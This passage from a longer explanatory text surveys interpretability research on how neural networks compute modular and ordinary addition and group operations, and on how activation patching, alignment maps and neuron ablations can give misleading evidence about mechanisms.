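½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

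All pairs with the same sum then lie on one line through the centre. On the clock face, 10 and 3 have their midpoint in the direction of 15°. So do 0 and 1, though their midpoint is further out. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is at 195°, on the same line but on the opposite side. Doubling any of these directions gives 30°, the right answer. An MLP can roughly double an angle t by using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The final score is

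|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc. They use the name "clock algorithm" for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues described. The pizza algorithm's extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network using this method therefore needs several circles, so that one can distinguish sums that another cannot.

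Two measurements distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how small changes to the two embeddings affect a logit. It is 100% if the logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings, as in the pizza algorithm. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference largely determines the logit, as the pizza algorithm's extra factor implies.

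| Measurement | Learned attention (clock) | Constant attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock formula could have considered 75% a reasonable fit.

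When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm and networks with strong attention mostly learned the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Some networks may combine the two, with one circle working as a clock and another as a pizza. Many fit neither description, because only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later work.

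The pizza account was also incomplete, because it did not explain how the MLP doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues showed only that the doubling happens, by listing the MLP's outputs for every input. The paper's own explanation is that the neurons together approximate an integral, each supplying one term of the sum.

### One algorithm or two?

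In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a large modulus into smaller ones. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so a number below 91 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10. Each remainder limits the number to an evenly spaced set, and only 10 is in both sets.

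A neuron whose activation follows a wave can pick out such a set. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave repeats every 6 numbers, so the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on. With modulus 67, the wave's period is no longer a whole number, but the neuron still responds similarly to all numbers near a peak. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of numbers an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency gives more weight to an approximate coset that contains the answer, and adding the contributions of all the frequencies singles out the answer.

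They prove that a network needs few frequencies for this. If it learns m random frequencies for modulus n, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for modulus 59 and nine for modulus 10,000. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues then replaced neurons with fitted waves in MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, and this usually preserved accuracy.

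McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which stays the same procedure whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a linked list or a queue. On this view, their account describes the networks more generally than Zhong and colleagues' account and does not contradict it. A general description covers more networks partly because it specifies less, as Sun and Toneva's work on equivalent interpretations also showed. One-layer MLPs without trained embeddings still don't fit this description, because they learn every possible frequency, about half as many as the modulus, instead of a handful. McCracken and colleagues cannot explain why.

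A follow-up makes a bolder claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that supposed clock networks use the pizza's geometry. Before the ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero, a typical first-layer neuron computes

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If φ = φ′ in every neuron of a given frequency, those neurons together encode only the midpoint of the two numbers' positions, which is the point the pizza algorithm uses. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons encode both positions separately. They don't encode the clock algorithm's rotated point in either case. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two directions captured over 99% of the variation among the first-layer neurons they examined, and the points formed the same disc.

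Their statistics suggest that the two kinds of network are nearly the same rather than identical. On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, they differed by only 0.03 in which inputs activate their neurons most. Both differed by 0.17 or more from an MLP that receives the two numbers side by side. But the 0.03 difference is statistically significant, and the distance between clocks and pizzas was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that a few neurons in the networks with learned attention respond to a + b directly, as in the clock. The difference that Zhong and colleagues measured is therefore real, but it seems to lie in how much multiplication the attention layer adds to a shared mechanism.

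Nanda and colleagues fitted products of waves to the neurons after the ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted sums of waves before it. Both descriptions can be right about the same neuron, because passing a sum of two waves through a ReLU creates products of them.

Algorithms can even appear to differ because of the order in which someone lists the numbers. Earlier work reported that transformers use all frequencies for modular multiplication, without the sparse structure seen in addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to the choice of basis. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, so each nonzero number has an exponent. To multiply 2 by 4, one adds their exponents, 2 and 4, and gets 6, which is the exponent of 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. With the numbers listed by exponent, multiplication becomes addition and the sparse structure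 appears.

### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The six ways of reordering three cards form another. Two reorderings in a row always have the same effect as a single reordering, and a network can learn to predict which one. Two teams trained the same kind of network on such tasks and disagreed about what it had learned.

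In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained the networks through representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. If the corners of an equilateral triangle are labelled A, B and C for the three cards, each reordering is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix ρ can describe. The sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, called its character, is 2 for leaving everything in place, −1 for the other two rotations and 0 for the three reflections.

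In this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the character of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. When c is correct, this product is the identity matrix and the score is 2, while every wrong candidate scores 0 or −1. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the character is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)).

Chughtai and colleagues tested this on the 120 permutations of five objects. The characters of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%. The embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, and the two representations need exactly 17.

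Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture and task. Two of the six card reorderings leave A in first position. They form a subgroup, because combining them never moves A. The other four reorderings split into the two that move A to second position and the two that move it to third. Sets of this kind are called cosets. A network can use them to check whether A ends up in front:

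1. Note which position the first reordering moves A to.
2. Note which position the second reordering moves to the front.
3. If the two positions match, A ends up in front.

A neuron can do the comparison by giving the three positions the values −1, 0 and 1 and subtracting one value from the other. The result is 0 only if the positions match. The ReLU discards negative results, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. When either neuron is active, the network favours the answers that do not have A in front. Nine such checks, one for each card and position, identify the reordering.

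Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six. More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were practically constant within them. They then changed the five-object networks in some ways that should matter if their account is right and in others that should not.

| Change | Average accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
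| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% | about 22 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last result best distinguishes the two accounts. With an absolute value, one neuron can do the comparison that otherwise takes two, so the coset account predicts an improvement. Stander and colleagues see no reason to expect that improvement if the network multiplies matrices.

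The three-card example shows why the network's outputs can't reveal which algorithm it uses. Suppose a network scores each candidate by how many cards it puts in the right position. The right answer scores 3. A candidate that differs from it by a reflection scores 1, and one that differs by a rotation scores 0. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 2, 0 and −1, which are the characters. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so a network that counts cards and one that multiplies matrices would give identical predictions. Evidence from the hidden layer favoured cosets. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication there, except for the representation that consists of a single number, +1 or −1.

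Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but neither had explained how the neurons work together. Each of the six matrices for the cards rearranges the triangle's corners among themselves. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors with this property a ρ-set. In their account, a neuron's response to an input is the position of one corner along a fixed line after the reordering has moved that corner. The response comes from a representation's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues said. It takes only three values, one for each corner, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues said. The values −1, 0 and 1 in the comparison above are the positions of the three corners along such a line, up to scale.

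For inputs x and y and a candidate answer z, the whole circuit is

score(z) = − Σ_{b, b′} (bᵀρ(z)b′) × ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

where a is the direction of the line and the sum runs over all pairs of corners b and b′. The triangle needs nine neurons, one for each pair. The new claims are that every pair is present and that all the neurons use the same line. If so, the score depends only on how z differs from the right answer, and the network treats all inputs alike.

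This also explains why networks learn one representation of the five-object group much more often than another of the same dimension, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so the circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

### Explanations that have to prove something

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using a method that *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had tested on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The method turns an explanation into a proof that a network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. Running every input gives a small network's exact accuracy, but an explanation that captures the mechanism should allow a proof that takes less computation. The method therefore scores an explanation by how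 close the proved minimum comes to the true accuracy and by how little computation the proof takes.

Wu and colleagues' proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find out by how much its right answer leads the best wrong answer.
3. Calculate from the weights how far the real network's logits could depart from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as correct only if the lead is larger than the possible departure.

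If the lead is 5 and the logits can depart by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they can depart by 6, the input counts as a failure, even if the network answers it correctly. The ρ-set account reduces the computation needed for the second step, because its idealised network treats all inputs alike and checking one is enough. For a group G and m neurons, the total time grows with m|G|², whereas the time to run every input grows with m|G|³.

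They applied this to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

| Method | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | – |
| ρ-set explanation, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-set explanation, without networks known to deviate from it | 91.7% | – |

The average was 50.4% because the proof guaranteed close to 100% for about half of the networks and nothing for the rest. Among the failures, Wu and colleagues found some networks whose neurons did not all use the same line and others that lacked some pairs of vectors. All 100 networks had neurons that fitted both earlier descriptions, so looking at neurons one by one would not have revealed either problem.

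The proof exposes such gaps because it must hold even in the worst case that the explanation allows. In the coset account, a neuron's response is constant on certain sets, but its values there are unspecified, so a proof must allow for values that would give wrong answers. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, errors on different inputs can cancel in the average loss.

Ordinary interventions had been less strict tests in this case too. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network for which they knew the coset account was wrong, and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the account, but the fact that it passed them was weak evidence that it was right.

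A failed proof also doesn't refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for the coset account may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions, and that the account still contains real observations. Such proofs are also difficult to scale up. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which studied one-layer transformers without MLPs, identifies the accumulation of small, unstructured errors as a key obstacle, since a worst-case bound has to add them all up.

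### Ordinary addition in language models

There are at least three accounts of how language models add ordinary numbers, and none has a comparable proof. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, attribute the ability to a collection of heuristics, in which individual neurons recognise simple patterns, such as an operand or a result within a certain range, and raise the logits of the answers that fit. No single neuron determines the sum, but their combined effect gives one answer the highest logit.

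*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a version of the clock. According to the paper, models represent a number on a helix, which combines several circles with a straight component that grows with the number. The models then combine the helices of the two operands into the helix of the sum.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, they found one path that estimates the sum and another that computes its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they give 95.

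These accounts conflict less than their names suggest. A neuron that is active only when the sum n ends in 5 would count as a heuristic, and it would also belong to a last-digit path. But its activity can be written exactly as a sum of waves:

(1/10) Σ_{k=0}^{9} cos(2πk(n − 5)/10)

A sum of waves with periods such as 10, 5 and 2, which also appear in the helix, can equal 1 if n ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. The helix's straight component could likewise supply the rough size that Lindsey and colleagues found in a separate path. One set of neurons could therefore support all three descriptions.

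The accounts disagree about how a model gets from two numbers to their sum. If it rotates one number's position by the other's angle, it should add every pair in its range equally well. A collection of learned patterns can have gaps, so a model that relies on one should fail on pairs where too few patterns apply. Differences between models are not enough to explain the disagreement, because Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark. Finding the sum's position on a circle does not show that the model used rotation, the "clock" method, since a "pizza" network produces the same position from a midpoint. Checking whether the logits depend on the difference between the operands would help distinguish the two methods.

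*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives evidence for a compact, shared mechanism in at least one model, Llama-3.1-8B. When asked what month comes six months after August, the model first adds 8 and 6 in base 10 and then converts 14 into February. It does not use one-step modular addition, which small transformers can learn. The model uses the same mechanism for weekdays and hours. The paper traces the addition to 28 neurons, which write to periodic features with several different periods.

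*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) places these neurons in the MLP of layer 18 and treats the result as a reason to trust the model on unseen additions, as long as this circuit continues to control the output. It is hard to explain why so few neurons would serve several kinds of question if each kind had its own set of rules. The model could still be using heuristics, because 28 neurons that respond to digits and ranges could also be reused across questions. The study covers one model and three cyclic concepts, and concentrates on the addition step.

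*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic structure in the number representations of every kind of language model it examines. Only some of these models also arrange the numbers so that a linear readout can separate the relevant classes, and which ones do depends on the training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer. Spikes in a frequency plot are therefore weak evidence that a model can use that structure to calculate. The paper also trains models from scratch on addition. When each number is a single token, the task allows several strategies, and the resulting representations vary with the optimizer. Researchers who find different mechanisms in separately trained models may therefore all be right.

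## Interventions that succeed without finding the mechanism

When researchers change an activation and the output changes as their explanation predicts, they usually count this as evidence for the explanation. In the networks trained to combine reorderings, the results of such experiments matched the coset account's predictions even where the account was wrong. An intervention can also create the predicted behaviour by making the network do something it never does on ordinary inputs. The risk is greater when researchers have many interventions to choose from. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads to patch, but a single MLP layer has infinitely many directions, and a search can find one that gives the desired result.

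### Patching along one direction

A component may carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in its activations. Let h be the activation on the prompt being run, h′ the activation on another prompt, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Patching along a direction v copies the value along v from another prompt and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. To find v, researchers can use distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the outputs as a proposed algorithm predicts.

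Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work for the wrong reason. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third passes information from the input to the output. The table shows the network running on x = 1, with values patched in from a run on x = 5.

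| Patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂, both completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the sum of h₁ and h₂ has the same effect as patching h₃, although patching either h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output. The patch raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 and leaves h₁ − h₂ at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The difference in h₁ between the two runs has activated h₂, which adds 4 to the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant. Replacing both units' values with those from the other run doesn't change the output, because h₂ is 0 on every input.

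### A misleading direction in GPT-2 small

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and its output weights turn their activations into only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space therefore have no effect on later computation, and many directions within them could happen to correlate with a feature.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in the IOI circuit. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about the repeated name's position. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, that seemed to carry the position. They then patched each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names. The names, objects and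 sentence template in these prompts were not in the DAS training data.

The scores below give the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
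| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that this part of the direction cannot affect the queries of the three name movers, so other heads may still respond to it. Removing it barely changes the effect of patching the residual-stream direction. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP layer slightly helps the model give the right answer. This is the same pattern as in the three-unit network.

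Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and trained a new direction on its activations. They patched along this direction and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real layer's output. The effect was even stronger than with the real weights. A successful direction in this layer is therefore not evidence that the layer learned anything about name positions. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, because the residual stream carries the feature between them and the MLP's activations contain some information about it.

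They recommend several checks on a direction that seems to work:

- Remove its disconnected part and see whether the effect survives.
- Compare how strongly the disconnected part and the rest vary with the feature.
- Patch the whole component.
- Search in the residual stream, where every earlier contribution at that token position has to pass.

They also tested the successful direction in a second way, at the last of these locations. They calculated which direction in the residual stream most affects which of the two names the name movers attend to. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction DAS had found, although DAS had used only the model's outputs. Random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.03.

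The same problem arises when editing facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that changed the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", and the effect again depended on the disconnected part of the direction. They showed that in many middle layers such interventions are nearly equivalent to ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by making a small change to one layer's weights. This may explain an earlier finding that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Such an edit is still useful for changing the model, but its success does not show where the fact was stored.

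### Whether this is an illusion

Members of the team behind DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accept that such directions exist but regard them as facts about the geometry of a network's representations rather than illusions.

Their main technical objection is that removing the disconnected part would also disqualify h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the three-unit network. The output depends on the hidden units only along the direction (0, 2, 1). Projecting h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), onto this direction gives (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

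However, this number comes from not rescaling the vector to length 1. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remaining part. After rescaling, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this calculation it removes the discrepancy.

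Another reason the check still fails in the three-unit network is that the misleading direction also passes. Only one direction affects the output, so any candidate with some effect is reduced to the same vector. GPT-2 small's MLP outputs 768 numbers, so different candidates can leave different remainders, and the check can tell the candidates apart. Wu and colleagues are also right, more generally, that activations often vary in ways that later layers ignore. A genuine direction can therefore have a disconnected part, and should be judged by whether the rest still works.

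Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP patch made the wrong name the model's top prediction in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can remove a large share of the logit difference while changing very little. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that four heads write the position signal, so a single component that shifts the difference by half is important even if it cannot change the answer alone. The average logit difference on their prompts was about 3.3, so the 46.7% reduction is much larger in absolute terms than the one in Wu and colleagues' example, though it is still a partial effect.

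The objection to the factual experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to support the algorithm "return the other prompt's answer", and it may not work for any other fact.

The two teams agree about where the position signal is in IOI. In their own DAS experiments, Wu and colleagues made the model follow the patched position in about 70% of cases by patching the residual stream after layer 8, but in only 4% by patching the MLP. They found the signal spread across layer 8's attention heads. Leaving out S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 reduced the success rate most, but patching a direction in those two heads alone worked in less than 20% of cases.

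Researchers still disagree about how to describe a layer that contains two signals that cancel. In the three-unit network, replacing h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference, suitably scaled, gives an output of x − x + x, and the "misleading" direction carries one of the three terms. This description fits the network's behaviour as well as the original does. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but think real layers are unlikely to contain many strong signals that cancel almost exactly, particularly since random weights give the same result. They also argue that heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, so a description that mixes their activations would be less natural. Wu and colleagues expect any sufficiently complex model to have several correct descriptions.

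This disagreement does not affect the practical conclusion for IOI, because neither team thinks the MLP supplies the position signal. Geiger is an author of both the reply and the version of the original paper published in 2024, which also suggests the two positions are fairly close.

### Maps flexible enough to do the task themselves

DAS can be described as rotating an activation, swapping some of the rotated coordinates with those from another input, and rotating back. Causal abstraction does not require a rotation, and any reversible function would do. The proof by Sutter and colleagues that this freedom lets any network match any algorithm makes five assumptions:

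- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer preserves all information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof builds the reversible function, or alignment map, layer by layer. It first rewrites each activation so that every coordinate alone identifies the original activation. Swapping a coordinate between two inputs then creates a combination that no single input produces and that identifies both. The map's inverse can send this combination to any unused activation, so the proof uses one that leads to the output the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused activations because the set of inputs is countable, while the set of possible activations is uncountable.

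So the map already computes the algorithm's answer, and the network only has to turn an activation into that answer. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from data or that it would work on new inputs.

Researchers trained maps of increasing complexity between a network's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. One task was to say whether x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ have the same truth value. With rotations, the variables for the two equalities were easy to find in the early layers of a small trained network but much harder to find in the third layer. With more flexible maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the map. In an untrained network, the most flexible map still reached over 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

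The untrained networks violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover these results. But some maps that should exist were hard to learn. For an algorithm that stores a copy of x₁, accuracy stayed near 50% even in the trained network. With only 1,000 training examples, the map reached more than 99% accuracy on those examples, which fits the comparison with overfitting.

The perfect result for IOI in untrained language models came from test sentences that differed from the training sentences but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on new names, the flexible map failed in the untrained version but was still perfect in the trained one, where a rotation also did fairly well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a map that had learned its own answers from one that used something the model had learned.

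#### How to limit the map

Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. The same problem arose earlier with probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations, and researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

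The IOI results give some support to linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this into a formal argument. The linear map sometimes did better than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task. A linear map would also miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly.

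These restrictions would not have prevented the error with GPT-2 small's MLP either. The direction in that case was linear and worked on new names and a new template. Researchers could expose the error only by removing the direction's disconnected part or patching the whole layer. Training the same map on an untrained model can show that the map is too powerful, and testing it on new names can show memorisation, but neither test shows whether the intervention has activated a dormant pathway.

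### Every subset of twelve neurons

Setting ordinary neurons to zero can also produce a false success, without a trained direction or map, as Yavuz (2026) found in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* A demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire prompted the study. Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba" when Goodfire removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons left the answer unchanged. To find out how many neurons in such a group are necessary, Yavuz tested groups of 12, which are small enough to try all 4,096 subsets of each.

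In the first task, Qwen3-0.6B chose a country's capital from two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal did the most harm. Zeroing them reduced the margin, the logit difference between the right and wrong options, by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The 12 neurons also passed stricter tests. The sum of their separate effects almost exactly matched their combined effect, the results carried over to rephrased questions, and zeroing the same neurons reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

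But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the margin barely changed, even when the other question had the opposite letter as its answer. The neurons therefore did not seem to carry either the capital or the letter. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of 2.53, so setting them to zero removed a constant that the model relies on. Every test except the swap was consistent with the claim that these neurons store facts about capitals.

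Yavuz calls this swap a content-matched control. Random neurons are used to test whether any damage of this size would have the same effect. Values from another question of the same form are used to test whether the neurons matter to the task in general but carry nothing specific to the question. The neurons may still matter to the behaviour in that case, because the constant may be important for answering two-option questions.

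#### When different neurons give the same answer

The second task, run on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, used two-step questions like the riddle. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model must identify Simba first and then Scar. Yavuz patched 12 selected neurons with their values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The models then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Patching random neurons never had this effect.

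In the content-matched control, values from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin, typically by 85% to 92% of its original size, compared with 152% to 189% for values from the matching simpler question. Around half of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba". The rest seems to depend on the content. Patching the same neurons in a different two-step question, with values from that question's own first step, typically reduced the margin by only 9% to 18%. Both results varied widely between questions.

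The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model, and on some other questions a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, Yavuz found two subsets with no neurons in common that each changed the preferred answer. Yavuz determined this by comparing logits and did not check what text the models would generate with either subset patched.

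Two such subsets can belong to one mechanism. Suppose the margin is 2 and each of the 12 neurons lowers it by 0.5. Any five neurons change the answer, so two separate groups of five both succeed, although all 12 contribute in the same way. If the margin is 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The effects in Yavuz's experiment were roughly additive, with clear departures in only about 1% of neuron pairs. As the example suggests, separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is weak evidence.

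Yavuz recommends reporting the original margin, the size of every subset sufficient to change the answer, and a content-matched control. Even then, a test of every subset covers only the neurons selected at the start. The selection favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. The patches also changed activations only at the last token of the prompt.
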